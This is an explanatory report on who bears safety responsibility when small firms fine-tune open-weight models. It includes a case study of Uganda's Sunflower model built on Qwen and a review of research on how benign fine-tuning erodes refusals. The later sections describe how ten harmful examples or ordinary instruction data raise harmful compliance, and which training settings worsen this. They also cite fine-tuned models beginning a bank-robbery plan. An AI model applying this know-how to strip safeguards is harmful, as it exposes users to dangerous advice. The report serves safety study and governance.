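# Who is responsible for safety when small local firms deploy open-weight AI models under weak regulation

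## Open-weight models, the firms that adapt them, and what responsibility means

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, modify and run without going through the company that trained it. Small companies and non-profits in Africa and Asia take such models, often Chinese ones, train them further on local languages or records, and use them to answer questions from farmers, patients, borrowers and clerks. These firms often have no safety staff, and many work in countries that have no AI law or lack the means to enforce one. If one of these models gives a patient dangerous advice, several organisations will have contributed to it, and it may be unclear which of them had a duty to prevent the harm, which could have prevented it, and which will pay for it.

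### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program turns a text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations, and produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Changing the weights changes the model's behavior, even when the program stays the same.

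The company that trains the model (the model maker) sets its weights in stages. In pretraining, it runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each word, adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a pretrained model, which only continues text. Given a question about a lethal dose, it might answer or add five more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. The company then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on pairs of responses where a person or another model has marked the better one. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. The result is a chat model, which follows instructions but declines some of them.

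This procedure puts the model's tendency to refuse in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate safety component. When a local firm fine-tunes the model, it continues the training on a smaller dataset of its own, which alters those weights or adds a few new ones that change their effect. Nothing in this process protects the refusals unless the firm adds a safeguard, and even harmless training data can weaken them. A firm can also run a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, but it protects users only where somebody has installed it.

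### What release changes

Developers of closed models serve customers through an API, a connection to servers that the developer controls. They can therefore check who their customers are, watch for misuse, enforce their usage policies, and patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be hazardous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with open-weight models and finds no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies of weights already released.

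Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close one it has already opened. Their point carries some weight because three of the contributors work at Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases such models. They add that the maker can no longer see what people do with the model, and that a fix helps only those downstream developers who choose to adopt it. A firm that has already fine-tuned the old version would have to fine-tune the new one and test it again, so even a well-meaning firm has a reason to put off the fix.

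"Open-weight" also means less than "open". Tse and colleagues note that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A local firm can change any of the model's weights but cannot inspect the examples that taught the model to refuse requests.

How much control the maker loses depends on where the copy runs. Some firms rent an open-weight model on another company's servers instead of downloading it. Alibaba, for example, distributes its Qwen models through its own cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Whoever runs those servers can monitor use much as the operator of a closed model can. Oversight is harder when a firm runs the model on its own machine.

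The developer's inability to recall a downloaded model is also an attraction for that firm. Rai mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. A start-up in Nairobi that has downloaded its model does not have to worry about such a ban.

### Why local firms choose open weights

Most accounts of why firms adapt open-weight models put cost first. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, adapted a Chinese model with about a million legal files to make JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Simons told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that development and maintenance had cost roughly $25,000, and that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million (*Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions*, 2026). The second figure is the founder's estimate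 for an option Simons didn't use, and Xinhua has an interest in a comparison that favors Chinese models. Other reporting also describes savings. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale story, describes Kenyan firms processing large volumes of documents for a fraction of what the main American suppliers charge.

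Kenya also has few of the specialised chips (GPUs) that run these models, so developers there favour models that need less computing, as Michael Michie, who runs a start-up in Kenya, explained in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). Running the model itself also lets a bank keep identity documents and client files on its own servers. But according to the allAfrica story, running a model in-house takes skills, chips and servers, so the firm swaps dependence on a model company for dependence on hardware and cloud suppliers.

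Some firms use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses Z.ai's GLM models for data extraction, classification and some customer queries, and Western models for complex or sensitive work. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant meant to comply with Islamic law, is also built on an adapted Chinese model, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper.

Qwen has more than 150,000 derivatives, the modified versions of a model that people publish, on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, according to Munga (2026) in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Google's models come second with 83,000. Hugging Face's own report, as reproduced by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen, with 180 to 210 new repositories added a day over the first seven months of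 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

None of these figures counts working services. Some repositories only repackage a model to run on cheaper machines, and a firm that keeps its fine-tuned copy private does not appear in the figures. The best available number for Africa is even vaguer. *The New York Times*, in an extract on the website Human Progress, wrote that thousands of developers had turned to Chinese models within a year.

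### The chain from model maker to user

Suppose a small clinic company in Nairobi wants a Swahili assistant that answers health questions over WhatsApp. The company downloads a chat model, fine-tunes it on its own appointment messages and puts it online.

The model maker chose the pretraining data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, ran any tests done before release, and wrote the documentation and the licence. It knows a good deal about the model as released, but does not know that the clinic exists.

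The hosting site stores the files and can require documentation, remove a model or suspend an account. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI developed from a 2024 workshop, points out that these powers reach uploaders more effectively than downloaders because enforcement works through user logins. Hugging Face's third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds, so the clinic may well start from a copy that the model maker never handled.

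The local firm chooses the training data, the standing instructions, any guard model, and when a nurse takes over. Only the firm can read the conversations and decide whether to launch. Partnership on AI would call it both a "model adapter" and an "application developer", and concedes that safety measures for a particular use can strain smaller organisations.

The user sees a chat window. She can ignore the advice or complain about it, but she probably doesn't know which model produced it or who modified the model before it reached her.

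Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, represent this arrangement as a directed graph whose nodes are models and datasets, with an arrow from each node to any other it was used to make. A firm generally knows which models and datasets went directly into its own model, perhaps those one step further back, and little beyond. Fine-tuning also makes it hard to tell from the finished model which earlier model or dataset caused a given behaviour, so it is harder to trace a failure or assign liability. They use the term "dispersed control" for cases where someone upstream can make a change that no adjustment downstream can undo.

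Their example of dispersed control is an upstream update that breaks a downstream product. That cannot happen to a downloaded copy, because the maker's updates don't reach it. The clinic's problem is closer to the opposite, since the maker cannot push a fix to its copy and the clinic cannot redo the pretraining.

### The harms at issue

A small firm's assistant can cause everyday harms. It might tell a diabetic to double a missed dose, talk a borrower into a loan she cannot repay, write a convincing scam message, write abuse aimed at a particular person, or give a suicidal teenager a method. Services in such areas already exist. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, describes Yotu Health, a Kenyan app that helps people track blood sugar and manage medication schedules. ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa* describes Cliniva, which runs two small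 women's clinics in Nairobi and a WhatsApp health chatbot that uses open models with the company's own guardrails. Neither article reports any harm.

Some items on that list can have causes other than a model's failure to refuse. A wrong dose may come from a model that handles Swahili badly, and a model that refuses every medical question would be useless to a clinic. Cliniva's Yulia Sidorova worries that models without local data "can become dangerous", because a pregnancy in rural Kenya differs clinically from one in London. If she is right, adapting the model is itself a safety measure, even though it may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

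Most writing on the risks of open weights focuses on larger dangers than those from small local firms' deployments. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only models near the frontier of capability, and its "red lines" concern cyber offence, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's pre-release tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which measured, among other things, how well the model handled practical questions relevant to biological weapons.

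In catastrophic misuse, someone removes the safeguards on purpose, and no duty on small firms would stop them. The clinic, by contrast, wants its safeguards to work and may have lost them without noticing. Partnership on AI draws a similar line between deliberate misuse and reckless use, which it traces to misguided or uninformed actions. Better instructions and inexpensive tests can do a lot to reduce reckless use but very little to prevent deliberate misuse. A model can therefore pass every catastrophic-risk test its maker sets and still tell someone to take the wrong pills after it is fine-tuned in Nairobi.

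### Four senses of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" in at least four senses, and those arguing about safeguards may not notice for some time that they mean different ones.

A *duty to act beforehand* requires someone to take precautions before anyone gets hurt, such as testing the assistant in Swahili. It may come from a statute, a licence or a professional standard. Laws often attach such duties to roles, such as "provider" and "deployer", and a firm that both fine-tunes and deploys a model can hold two roles at once.

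*Liability* determines who compensates the victim or pays the fine afterwards. It often follows from a broken duty, though some legal rules impose it without fault.

*Moral responsibility* is about who deserves blame. It depends on what an actor knew or should have found out, and on what else it could reasonably have done.

*Practical ability* is simply the power to prevent the harm, and it depends on access, money, skill and timing.

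Different kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose a clinic fine-tuned an open-weight model on appointment messages, which weakened its refusals, and the assistant then gave a teenager a method of suicide. The clinic had the last practical chance to prevent this. The model maker could have made the refusals sturdier or supplied tests to run after fine-tuning, but it could do nothing once the clinic had its copy. How much blame the clinic deserves depends on whether a competent small developer would have known that training on appointment messages could weaken refusals. The maker's share depends on whether it knew of the risk and warned people. A court might hold only the clinic liable because it can't reach the maker. If the clinic had neither savings nor insurance, the family would receive no money even after winning the case.

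Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can". If so, a firm with four employees and no safety specialist has no duty to run tests it cannot run, but it can still decline to launch a health assistant it cannot test. Declining can also harm people, though, if their alternative is no advice at all or a foreign model trained without data on patients like them. How far inability excuses a firm probably depends on how much a basic test costs and who could pay for it. Liability is also relevant, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats liability rules and insurance as ways of distributing the costs of harm that also shape how much people invest in protection beforehand.

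### Two forms of weak regulation

Regulation can be weak because no binding law requires the clinic or the model maker to do anything specific about an AI system. It can also be weak because the state lacks oversight capacity. A law exists, but the state has nobody who can test an assistant in Swahili, investigate a complaint or collect a fine, so the clinic has a legal duty but little reason to expect anyone to check. A country can have either weakness or both.

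Evidence on how common each form is tends to be general. An observer in China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, said that many African institutions were digitising rapidly without strong frameworks for governing AI. On capacity, Brookings, a US think tank, judged Africa ill-equipped to enforce safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear risks from advanced AI. Brookings was discussing US export licensing, and enforcing those safeguards is much harder than checking a health chatbot, so its judgement only partly applies here.

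Even where there are no AI rules, laws on data protection, consumer protection, negligence and medical practice can apply to a chatbot, and courts sometimes enforce such laws forcefully. ImpactAlpha recounts how Kenya's high court suspended a $2.5 billion health agreement with the United States for breaching rights over health data. But that case concerned a public agreement between two governments. An inspector who wants to know why a clinic's AI assistant gave a particular answer has to find the firm, obtain its copy of the model, and then work out which of several organisations introduced the fault. Hopkins and colleagues expect such supply chains to hinder regulators who try to audit a system from end to end.

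## Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on Alibaba's Qwen

In October 2025 Sunbird AI, a non-profit research organisation in Kampala, released two language models for Uganda, which has about 40 languages. It made Sunflower 14B and Sunflower 32B (the numbers are billions of weights) by further training Qwen 3, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Sunbird published a paper, model cards and much of its data, so readers can check who supplied which safeguards.

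In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) give an example of the gap they wanted to fill. When someone asks in Acholi how to apply for a passport, Sunflower lists the steps, while ChatGPT interprets one word as "kilometres" and asks which of several places the user means.

According to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*, the organisation has a five-year agreement with Uganda's ICT ministry to put translation tools into public systems. One of these serves the Parish Development Model, a programme for people in the subsistence economy, most of whom don't speak English.

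Sunflower is best read as a fairly favourable case, at least for documentation, because a non-profit built it. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's IDRC, a public research funder, paid for the work, and Makerere University helped with the translations. A start-up has to earn money and has good reasons to keep its data private, so it would probably publish less. But it would start from the same Qwen weights, know as little about Alibaba's training data, and have just as much trouble finding safety examples in Lugbara.

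### How Sunbird built the models

Akera and colleagues gathered about a billion characters of text and cut it to 750 million by removing duplicates and clutter. Much of the text had never been online. They scanned out-of-print books and textbooks, and transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from Simba FM, a local radio station. Bible translations covered 28 languages, some in archaic forms. For languages with very little text, they trained a separate model to translate English sentences into them, so Sunflower learned partly from machine translation.

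The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on over 30 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in 119 languages. Even if every token were a single character, that would be 40,000 times as much text as Sunbird added.

Training had three stages. One was continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on the new text. This took about eight hours on eight H200 chips for the 32B model and six hours on four for the 14B. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the larger run would cost about $250, not counting prototypes and failed attempts. Computing was probably a much smaller obstacle than collecting the text and finding people who speak the languages.

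Sunbird then taught the models to follow instructions using 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The paper sorts the examples into translation, question answering, summarising and correcting text, creative writing, and explaining local culture. It has no category for requests the model should decline.

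After the second stage, the models translated well but chatted badly. They got stuck in endless loops and made things up. The third stage, which the paper classes as reinforcement learning, was meant to fix this using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In one pair, the preferred answer uses "Kabaka" rather than "Mwami" as the title of Buganda's king. In another, the preferred answer is a cover letter in Rukonjo and the rejected one is a single phrase repeated over and over.

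Model makers also use such pairs to teach refusals. Sunbird could therefore have used the same method to strengthen Sunflower's refusals, but the paper describes using it only to reduce loops and false statements.

Akera and colleagues mainly tested translation. They had a language model write 100 English sentences on 20 topics and professional translators put them into 31 languages. The main score was chrF, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short character sequences a model's translation shares with the translator's version. Into English, Sunflower 32B averaged 0.435, against 0.408 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.354 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. From English, the smaller Sunflower model did best, averaging 0.366, against 0.301 for Gemini and 0.235 for GPT-4o. Across both directions, Sunflower 32B averaged 0.400 and unmodified Qwen3-32B averaged 0.192, so the extra training clearly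 improved translation.

The averages combine results that varied widely by language. From Lugbara into English, Sunflower 32B scored 0.452 and Gemini 0.250, but Gemini scored higher in Luganda and Swahili. No model scored much above 0.2 in Pokot.

The 20 topics include obstetric advice, conversations between doctors and patients, and emergencies. But a model can translate a sentence about pregnancy correctly and still give a pregnant woman bad advice. The only published score for knowledge is on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where Sunflower 32B averaged 41.7% in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Guessing would give about 25%, and GPT-4o scored 64.8%. Better language may even add some danger, since a wrong answer is more convincing when it is in fluent Luganda.

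### Pretrained model or chat model

Sunbird's own pages give conflicting accounts of whether it started from a pretrained model or a chat model. The difference matters because a chat model comes with some refusals, which whoever adapts it has to preserve, while a pretrained model has few, so they have to be built in.

Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF*, the page for a compressed version, lists Alibaba's pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, as the parent. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-FP4A16*, the page for another compressed version, places the chat model, Qwen3-14B, between the pretrained model and Sunflower. The original *Sunflower-14B Model Card* on Hugging Face also listed the chat model as the parent. The 2026 update of that card, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B*, shows only the pretrained model, perhaps because the site now displays the earliest ancestor instead of the immediate parent. The paper's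 phrase "the base Qwen 3 models" could mean either.

Sunflower 32B almost certainly began as a chat model, and the 14B, which went through the same stages, very probably did too. Akera and colleagues mixed conversations into the first stage "to prevent catastrophic forgetting of the original instruction tuning", which a pretrained model would not have had. Alibaba also had not released a pretrained Qwen model at the 32B size, and users on Hugging Face were still asking for one in late 2025, about six months after the 32B chat model came out.

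Qwen's refusals may still not have survived Sunbird's training. In a discussion thread on the Qwen page, a user quotes developers who also wanted the missing pretrained model and tried to recreate it by pretraining the chat model further to remove its conversational habits. Sunbird used the same kind of training for another purpose and added conversations to limit the damage. Akera and colleagues do not say whether any of those conversations contained a refusal.

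### What Sunbird tested, filtered and warned about

The paper reports one exercise that dealt with safety. Volunteers who spoke many of the languages tried the models online and in person, with attention to "safety and bias" as well as ability, though the online campaign looked mainly for bad translations. Sunbird wrote extra training examples to fix the problems they reported, which may have taught the model to refuse some requests. But Akera and colleagues give no number of volunteers, list of harmful prompts or refusal rate. The limitations they describe concern quality, such as invented facts, trouble with slang, and replies in Acholi to questions in Dopadhola.

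Neither the paper nor the model cards include results from a harm benchmark, which measures how many of a fixed set of dangerous requests a model answers. They also don't include an over-refusal rate, so a clinic could not tell from them whether Sunflower declines ordinary medical questions. Sunbird may have run such tests without publishing the results.

The evidence on data filtering is also thin. According to the original 14B card and Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B*, filtering was meant to remove harmful content. The paper instead describes removing page headers, scanning errors and stray characters, and the updated 14B card no longer mentions harmful content. Even a thorough filter would have covered only the text Sunbird added and could not have removed anything dangerous that Qwen had already learned from Alibaba's 30 trillion tokens.

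Sunbird was more explicit about intended use. The original card says the 14B model is unsuitable for medical diagnosis or legal advice without human oversight, and that evaluation beyond translation and basic questions was limited. The updated card is milder and recommends human review for medical, legal or financial uses. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B* documentation page, last revised in May 2026, says the model should not be the "sole decision maker" in such areas.

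Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, by contrast, called Sunflower "the ChatGPT for Uganda" in *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*. The ministry's permanent secretary, who launched it, imagined a mother in Mbarara asking health questions in Runyankole and getting accurate answers. The paper prints Sunflower's reply to a parent who asks in Rutooro what to do about a child's fever. The reply warns that malaria can be life-threatening and recommends plenty of water. The extract is cut short, so it is unclear whether the model went on to recommend a clinic, but it does show that people will ask such questions. A parent who asks through an app will probably never see the model card.

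At launch, anyone who wanted the weights only had to log in to Hugging Face, share contact information and accept conditions. That gives Sunbird a list of people to warn if it finds a fault, but the process does not check what they plan to do with the model. The original model card's page already listed ten further fine-tunes of the 14B model. Sunbird also offers compressed copies, of which the recommended one is 8.4 gigabytes, that run offline on a computer without a dedicated graphics chip.

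Sunbird has no more control over those copies than Alibaba has over Sunbird's. It also passes on responsibility in much the same way, stating on its organisation page that users are responsible for complying with local laws, data protection rules and ethical review.

Sunbird has much more control over the copies of Sunflower that it runs itself and offers through an API. It can replace a faulty model for every API customer at once, which it cannot do for downloaded copies. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower inference*, which documents an older version of the service, lists "usage tracking and monitoring", which could mean anything from counting requests to reading them for signs of harm. According to the same page, customers can write their own system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The API can also handle incoming WhatsApp messages, according to Sunbird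 AI's documentation index.

### Questions about China and Ugandan politics

An adapted model can also inherit views that the local developer didn't choose. In late 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower a set of questions in Luganda, three times each. Its researcher Alex Colville found that the answers were balanced on some subjects, including Taiwan's history, but close to the Chinese government's position on others. Sunflower's answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. Two answers about Chinese competition with Ugandan businesses stressed the benefits, and the third added that local firms had come under pressure.

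Colville also asked why Ugandan members of parliament are paid so much. They set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world for legislators and have caused public anger. Sunflower's answer attributed the pay to the members' hard work and the need to attract talent. Answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models mentioned the controversy.

This is limited evidence. Three repetitions are little guide to how often a model gives an answer, since a model that gives it only 37% of the time will still give it three times in a row about one time in twenty. The article doesn't list all the questions, describe a scoring method, or state whether Colville also asked Qwen about the salaries in Luganda. Asking why pay is so high also invites a justification.

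The causes are also uncertain. The answers on China plausibly come from Qwen, but showing this would require asking the unmodified model the same questions in Luganda. If Qwen answers the salary question differently, Sunflower can't simply have inherited its answer. That answer might come from Ugandan broadcasts and official texts in Sunbird's data, or from Sunflower's less reliable factual knowledge in Luganda. Colville worries that such models could help governments control what people read in neglected languages. That concern about the future is reasonable, but the article has no evidence that Uganda's government asked for the salary answer.

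According to the article, Sunbird had also made no public statement about building on Qwen, although its paper's abstract names Qwen 3. Still, anyone who speaks Luganda could easily have asked Colville's questions before the launch. Sunbird's published evaluation contains no comparable test of political answers.

### Later versions on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4

In 2026 Sunbird updated the 14B Sunflower model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The stated goals were accuracy, consistency and better instruction-following.

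Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* (2026) extends coverage to 67 African languages. Its GRPO training rewarded translation quality, factuality, staying in the right language and following instructions, but not harmlessness. Rewarding the model for following instructions might even weaken refusals, unless the reward was designed to preserve them.

Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* (2026) is built on the chat version of Google's Gemma 4 E2B instead of Qwen. It handles 69 languages and accepts speech, which helps people who can't read, but it often makes transcription errors, averaging 47 per 100 spoken words across 51 languages. A caller who asks about a dose could therefore get an answer to a different question, even if the model is good at refusing harmful requests.

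Neither of these newer cards reports a harm test. Both warn that the models can produce fluent, confident output that is wrong, and that such errors are harder to spot in languages with little data. But both omit the 2025 cards' specific warning about medical and legal use.

Sunbird labels both models as previews and asks people not to build production systems on them. Yet Sunbird AI's *Sunflower chat*, the guide to its current API, lists sunflower-9b as the default model. Sunflower-9b covers the same number of African languages as the Qwen3.5 preview, in the same three tiers of quality, so it is probably that preview or a close successor.

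Moving Sunflower from Qwen to Gemma also replaces one company's safety training with another's. Even if Sunbird had published a safety test of the old Sunflower, readers could infer little from it about the new one. A small team should switch base models when better ones appear, but it has to repeat its safety tests each time.

The table covers the main safeguards on Sunflower, as far as the published record goes.

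| Safeguard | Who could have supplied it | Who did |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the parent model | Alibaba; Google for the Gemma version | The model makers, through their chat models. Sunbird has published no measure of how much survived. |
| Refusal examples in Ugandan languages | Sunbird, with help from Alibaba or the funders | Nobody, as far as the paper and cards show. Sunbird may have added some after volunteers' reports. |
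| Filtering of harmful training text | Alibaba for Qwen's data, Sunbird for its own | Sunbird says it filtered its own text, but gives no method. |
| Harm tests after fine-tuning | Sunbird, the ministry, the funders or a university | Volunteers, informally and without published figures. |
| Warnings about medical and legal use | Sunbird, the ministry, and any firm offering the model to the public | Sunbird, on the 14B and 32B cards but not the two 2026 previews. The ministry promoted health questions. |
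| Control over downloads | Sunbird and Hugging Face | Both, at launch, by collecting contact details. |
| Monitoring of live use | Sunbird on its API; whoever runs a downloaded copy | Sunbird lists usage monitoring for its API. Nobody can monitor all the downloaded copies. |
| Human review of risky answers | The ministry, clinic or firm that deploys the model | Sunbird recommends it and leaves it to them. |
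| Repairs after release | Sunbird on its API; each holder of a downloaded copy | Sunbird has issued new versions, aimed at quality and language coverage. |

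## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Without a published harm test, nobody outside Sunbird can tell how often Sunflower still refuses harmful requests that Qwen would refuse. But researchers have tested many similar chat models by fine-tuning them on ordinary data and counting how many harmful requests they answer before and after. The count often goes up, and some models end up answering most of the requests.

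### The first results, in 2023

The finding goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's servers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the main measure was the share that got a 5.

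"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" is best known for showing that training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 1.8% to 88.8%. A clinic would never sabotage a model this way, but it might well train one on ordinary data, as the paper's other experiment did with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions paired with helpful answers. A single pass through Alpaca raised the share from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Dolly raised it somewhat less for both models.

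Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the settings that Meta recommended. The damage generally grew when they used a higher learning rate (which makes each training step change the weights more) and smaller batches (fewer examples per step). So a firm can weaken the refusals even if it follows Meta's recommendations, and can weaken them further if it chooses its own settings.

Refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more consistently than other refusals. This is a concern for a lender's assistant because fraud and economic harm are the kinds of misuse it is most likely to face.

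### 138 fine-tuned models

Llama 2 is now an old model, and two datasets cover little of the variety of data that firms use. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They started from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the sizes that Sunbird used.

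Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight models on five harmless English datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Every run used 1,600 examples. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. With LoRA, the method Sunbird used, this produced 120 models. They also ran full fine-tuning, which changes all the original weights, for two of the eight models on the three instruction datasets, producing 18 more.

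The refusal test used 288 of 720 harmful requests drawn from two public benchmarks. Two language models from different companies judged each answer. An answer counted as harmful compliance if it gave at least part of the help requested, and as safe if the model refused, lectured or offered a harmless alternative. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from the LoRA versions and 93.3% of those from the fully fine-tuned ones. No human checked their labels, so the exact rates of harmful compliance are less certain than the large differences between runs.

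Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if it raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points, which 84 of the 138 runs did. The table shows harmful compliance, in percent, for the LoRA versions.

| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca (nine runs) | After GSM8K or MedQA (six runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
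| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |

The kind of data mattered most. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 24 of its LoRA runs, Dolly in 21 and Code-Alpaca in 18. MedQA never weakened it, and GSM8K weakened it only in the three runs on OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose from 1% to between 24% and 36%.

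A clinic's data may weaken refusals even though it is medical. MedQA is an exam, and a clinic's records of people asking for things and receiving them may look more like Dolly. Sunbird's data is also hard to classify. Its instruction stage used mostly translations, a narrow task, but also 726 general examples. Those could be enough to weaken refusals, since compliance rose early in the runs that weakened them. In the runs that Cao and colleagues checked partway through, compliance had typically risen 9 points after only 200 examples, out of a final rise of 22.

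Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. On the three instruction datasets, it took Llama-3.1-8B to between 54% and 84%, and Qwen3-8B to between 41% and 71%. All 18 of these runs weakened refusal. LoRA is also cheaper, so a small firm probably has reason to choose it anyway.

Chance had a large effect on the results. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca that differed only in their random seed ended at 10%, 13% and 36%. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the gap between the best and worst seed was typically 5 points, but it reached 26. A firm that tests its assistant and then retrains it on the same data therefore cannot assume the old test result still holds.

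The starting model also matters. Ministral-8B answered about a quarter of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and 92% after one run on Code-Alpaca.

### Where the refusal gets lost

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might make the model forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with training for harmlessness. Counting refusals cannot separate these explanations, because a model that no longer distinguishes harmful requests gets the same score as one that distinguishes them but answers anyway. Cao and colleagues therefore looked inside the models.

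As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe tests whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, giving a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Cao and colleagues chose *w* and *b* so that 432 harmful requests got high scores and 432 harmless ones got low scores in the original chat model. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions. If it still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, the hidden states still contained that distinction in the same form.

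They applied the probe at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. The chat template is the set of fixed markers that a program adds after the request to open the assistant's turn.

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as ever in all 138 models. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in the Ministral version that answered 92% of harmful requests. Forgetting, at least in the sense that a probe can measure, therefore does not explain the weakened refusals.

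The results were different at the end of the template. Cao and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests as the difference between their average scores divided by the spread within the groups. A median of only 38% of the original separation remained in the runs that weakened refusal, against 87% in the other runs. Some loss is normal, since a probe for an irrelevant property, request length, also got worse. But the loss on harmfulness tracked the loss of refusals much more closely than the loss on request length did. The scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were.

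One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. They use a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. At the end of the template, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B and 1.01 after fine-tuning on maths problems, and the model refused both times. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 there, and the model began a numbered plan for the robbery. At the end of the request itself, the score was still clearly on the harmful side in all three versions.

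A refusal seems to depend on two steps. The model first represents the request as harmful, and that representation then makes a refusal the most probable way to begin the answer. Harmless fine-tuning weakens the second step but leaves the first largely intact.

The probe results show only that the weaker signal and the weaker refusals occur together, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence. They ran the same harmful request through a model that refused and through a copy fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, then transplanted the hidden state at the start of the answer from one model into the other. States from the last layers largely determined whether refusal words or compliance words scored higher. In the fine-tuned copy, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but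 the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase also halved harmful compliance without retraining, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

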